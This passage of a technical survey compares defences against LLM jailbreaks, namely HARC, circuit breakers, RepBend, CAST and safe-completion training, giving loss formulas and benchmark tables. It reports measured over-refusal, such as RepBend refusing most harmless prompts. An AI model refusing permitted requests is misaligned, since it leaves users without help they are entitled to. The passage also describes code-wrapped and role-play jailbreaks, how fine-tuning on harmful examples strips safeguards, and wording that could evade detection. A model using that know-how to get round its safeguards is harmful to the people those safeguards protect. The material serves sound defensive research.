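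The edit also made five models refuse more harmless prompts that look harmful, raising their refusal rates by 6 to 17 percentage points, though the rate fell by 5 points in Llama-2-7B. Stronger scaling isn't always safer. When the researchers quadrupled the weights of 5% of the heads of each kind, Llama-3-8B gave safe replies to only 1% of prompts with adversarial suffixes.

### Circuit breakers and representation bending

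Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, disrupt the production of harmful text instead of strengthening refusal. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + b · ‖h′_new − h′_old‖

In the first part, h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and retrained models on harmful text. Training pushes them towards right angles to each other, so the state that used to produce harmful text no longer occurs. The second part keeps activations on ordinary text, h′, close to their original values.

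For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from this training data and kept only the harmful answers. The method therefore doesn't depend on the model recognizing a harmful request, which should make it useful against wrappers. But it works only if the harmful reply produces activations similar to those in the training data, and a harmful answer written as code might not.

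In their tests on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. The success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. In *From Detection to Refusal*, however, circuit-breaker training reduced safe replies to a similar attack on the same model from 84% to 65%. The two papers used different test prompts and judges, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

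Representation bending, or RepBend, also pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, define its loss as

L = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − β · similarity + γ · KL

Each v is the change in activations between the original and retrained models. The first term keeps the change small on safe text, and the second makes it large on unsafe text. The third makes activations on different unsafe prompts more alike, so that the model refuses them consistently. The KL term penalises changes in the model's predictions on safe text.

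Yousefpour and colleagues report that their method reduces attack success by up to 95% with a negligible loss of usability. But when Chua and colleagues reimplemented it, Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The difference may come partly from the implementation, because Chua and colleagues' version squares the sizes of the changes and the original does not. With squaring, training pushes the model harder to keep increasing the change on unsafe text.

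### How HARC trains harm and refusal together

HARC trains a model so that harmful requests activate both the harm direction and the refusal direction, at the same tokens where Chua and colleagues measured them in jailbreaks. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Each p is the cosine similarity between an activation and its direction, and m is a target of 0.5. This is called a hinge loss because each term falls steadily to zero as p rises to m and stays at zero above it.

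Suppose a persona prompt produces a harm similarity of 0.4 and a refusal similarity of 0.1. The loss is (0.5 − 0.4) + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5, mostly because the refusal similarity is low. If training raises the refusal similarity to 0.45, the loss falls to 0.15.

For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refusal), so positive activation along either direction increases it. HARC applies the same losses to the start of the reply, using Chua and colleagues' separate directions for replies. The model can then still refuse if the harm becomes detectable only as it generates the reply.

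Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal losses apply to two to four late layers, which the method chooses automatically. The training adds about 84 million adjustable parameters, 1% of the model's size. It recomputes the directions every 200 steps as the model changes.

The formula has separate terms for harm and refusal and does not make refusal depend on harm. The model learns to link the two signals only because they appear together in the training data. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them.

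### HARC compared with other defences

Chua and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of jailbreak: rewritten requests, persuasion, nested fiction and code. They call their measure an attack success rate, but it is an average grade. A judge model graded each reply from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The untrained model's score of 0.430 therefore means an average grade of 2.72, not that 43% of the jailbreaks succeeded. The table also shows how often each model refused XSTest's harmless prompts, and its average score on five tests of general ability:

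| Method | Harmfulness, all jailbreaks | Harmfulness, code only | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.067 | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.645 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.343 | 28.3% | 0.559 |
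| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.060 | 10.0% | 0.660 |

Of the single methods, HARC best balances low harmfulness with few refusals of harmless prompts. DPO and RepBend score lower on harmfulness but refuse far more harmless prompts. HARC was especially effective against nested fiction, where it cut the harmfulness score from 0.245 to 0.010. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, its rate was 8.1%, slightly above the original model's 7.4%.

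The comparison is probably unfair to CAST. Chua and colleagues describe adding a refusal vector but no condition vector, which is ordinary steering. That would explain why over-refusal rose and general ability fell.

Much of HARC's benefit comes from ordinary training. Chua and colleagues added its parts one at a time and tested each version on all the jailbreaks except nested fiction:

| Training | Harmfulness, three jailbreaks | Harmfulness, code only | Over-refusal |
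|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| Writing refusals | 0.180 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| Writing refusals and keeping original predictions | 0.233 | 0.390 | 6.5% |
| The same, with the prompt loss | 0.120 | 0.270 | 3.9% |
| The same, with the reply loss | 0.113 | 0.220 | 7.8% |
| Full HARC, with both losses | 0.120 | 0.290 | 3.5% |

About 70% of the total drop in harmfulness came before the researchers added either loss on the harm and refusal directions. Adding those losses roughly halved the remaining harmfulness, but using both was hardly better than using the prompt loss alone, and the difference in over-refusal was about one prompt.

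HARC also reduced harmfulness in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, average harmfulness fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-72B, harmfulness fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The low over-refusal in the 8-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold at every scale.

### Why code-wrapped requests changed so little

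HARC lowered the harmfulness score for code-wrapped requests only from 0.350 to 0.290, and the activations for these requests stayed near those for harmless prompts. This is consistent with the model failing to recognize the harm, because strengthening the link between harm and refusal has no effect on a prompt that produces no harm signal. Persona prompts already activated the harm direction before training, and training moved them close to plain harmful requests along both the harm and refusal directions.

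Chua and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that the loss pushes an activation harder when it already has a component along the direction, so code-wrapped prompts receive almost no push. The formula implies the opposite. For an activation of length ‖h‖, the strength of the push is

√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖

This is largest when p is 0, and p is nearly 0 for code. A better explanation is that the model learned from plain harmful requests and did not generalise to code. The training would then have taught it to respond to features of plain requests that code-wrapped ones lack.

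Even so, the result does not prove that the model fails to recognize the harm. The harm signal might be present at the request's tokens, where HARC does not read it, or the model might represent harm in code along a different direction. The version with only the reply loss had the best score on code, 0.220, which fits the moderate harm signal that Chua and colleagues found in replies to code-wrapped prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, full HARC lowered the score for code from 0.688 to 0.242. A larger model may recognize more of the harm in code, which would give the training a stronger signal to tie to refusal.

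DPO's lower score of 0.157 needs another explanation. This method trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to make the safe one more likely. General reluctance could explain part of the result, since the model also refused almost half of XSTest's harmless prompts, but RepBend caused far more over-refusal and still scored 0.295 on code. DPO may also make harmful text less likely whether or not the model recognizes the request. That would fit Orgad and colleagues' evidence that producing harmful content and refusing it depend on largely different weights. But in Qwen2.5-7B, DPO lowered the score for code only from 0.417 to 0.397, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

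### How easily HARC can be undone

Anyone who can retrain the model can remove HARC's protection. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama-3.1-8B, it returned to the original model's behaviour after about 160 harmful examples. Ordinary refusal training was about as fragile, while circuit breakers kept partial protection for up to about 400 examples. The RepBend model's harmfulness stayed at zero, but it refused almost everything.

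Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's fragility to its changing only a small part of the activation space, which also helps preserve the model's other abilities. This weakness matters most for models with public weights, because users who can only send prompts can't fine-tune away the model's defences.

Such users could still design prompts to defeat HARC, and Chua and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked. An attacker might look for wording that keeps both signals low, as code wrappers already seem to do. HARC's scores therefore measure only how well it resists existing jailbreaks.

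### Judging the output instead of the request

Another approach is to train the model on whether its answer is safe, rather than on whether the request is harmful. OpenAI calls this safe-completion training and used it for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe three kinds of response that the model learns to choose between: a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative. During reinforcement learning, each response then receives a reward of

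r = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly harmful answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives, so a refusal that offers them can also get a high reward.

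The method suits nested requests because the same harmful instructions should receive a low safety score whether the user asked for them directly or inside a story. It could also suit a list with one harmful question, because a reply that safely answers the others can still earn a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use to compare safe-completion training with refusal training. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left safety on malicious requests about the same. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

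GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less informative because the grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and rewards the alternatives that safe-completion training encourages.

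None of these tests compared the same request with and without a wrapper. The model also has to predict, before or while it writes, which answers would be unsafe. If it doesn't recognize the harm in code, it may still write a harmful answer, and a judge that misses the harm during training would reward that answer.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 newer models adjust their answers to a user's intent. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. On the dual-use versions, a judge model rated 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. These figures show that a lack of detail doesn't make an answer safe, but they don't show that it makes an answer more dangerous, since models may have given high-level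 answers to the riskiest prompts.

Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues tested five phrasings of each dual-use prompt. On average, models answered all five safely for 53% of the prompts, none safely for 21%, and only some safely for the remaining quarter.

The researchers then looked for a distinction similar to the one between recognition and conversion failures. They took prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model whether each called for a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. If the model chose a full answer, they counted a detection failure. Otherwise, they counted a failure to carry out the right policy.

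Both kinds of failure were common, and GPT-5.4's were more often the second. This resembles a conversion failure, but as with the safety checks before translation, a model may recognize a risk only when asked about it.

### Which failure each defence can repair

| Defence | Failure it can repair | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Conversion failure | The condition vector can detect harm in the wrapped prompt |
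| Weight scaling | Weak recognition or weak conversion | The detection or refusal components are still active |
| HARC | Conversion failure, in the prompt or early in the reply | The prompt or reply activates the harm direction |
| Circuit breakers and RepBend | Harmful output after either failure | The model's internal state resembles those in the harmful training data |
| Safe-completion training | Potentially both | The judge recognizes harmful answers, and the model learns to predict which answers are harmful |

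Role-play is the best match for CAST and HARC because the harm signal is still strong over the request tokens. However, both methods need to read the signal there, since most of it has disappeared by the assistant-start tokens. For tool calls, a judge would have to assess the model's actions as well as its text, since a polite refusal can accompany a harmful call.

For code-wrapped requests, training probably needs to improve harm recognition first. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when computing the harm and refusal directions. The examples should also include harmless requests in the same code wrapper, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse the format instead of the harm.
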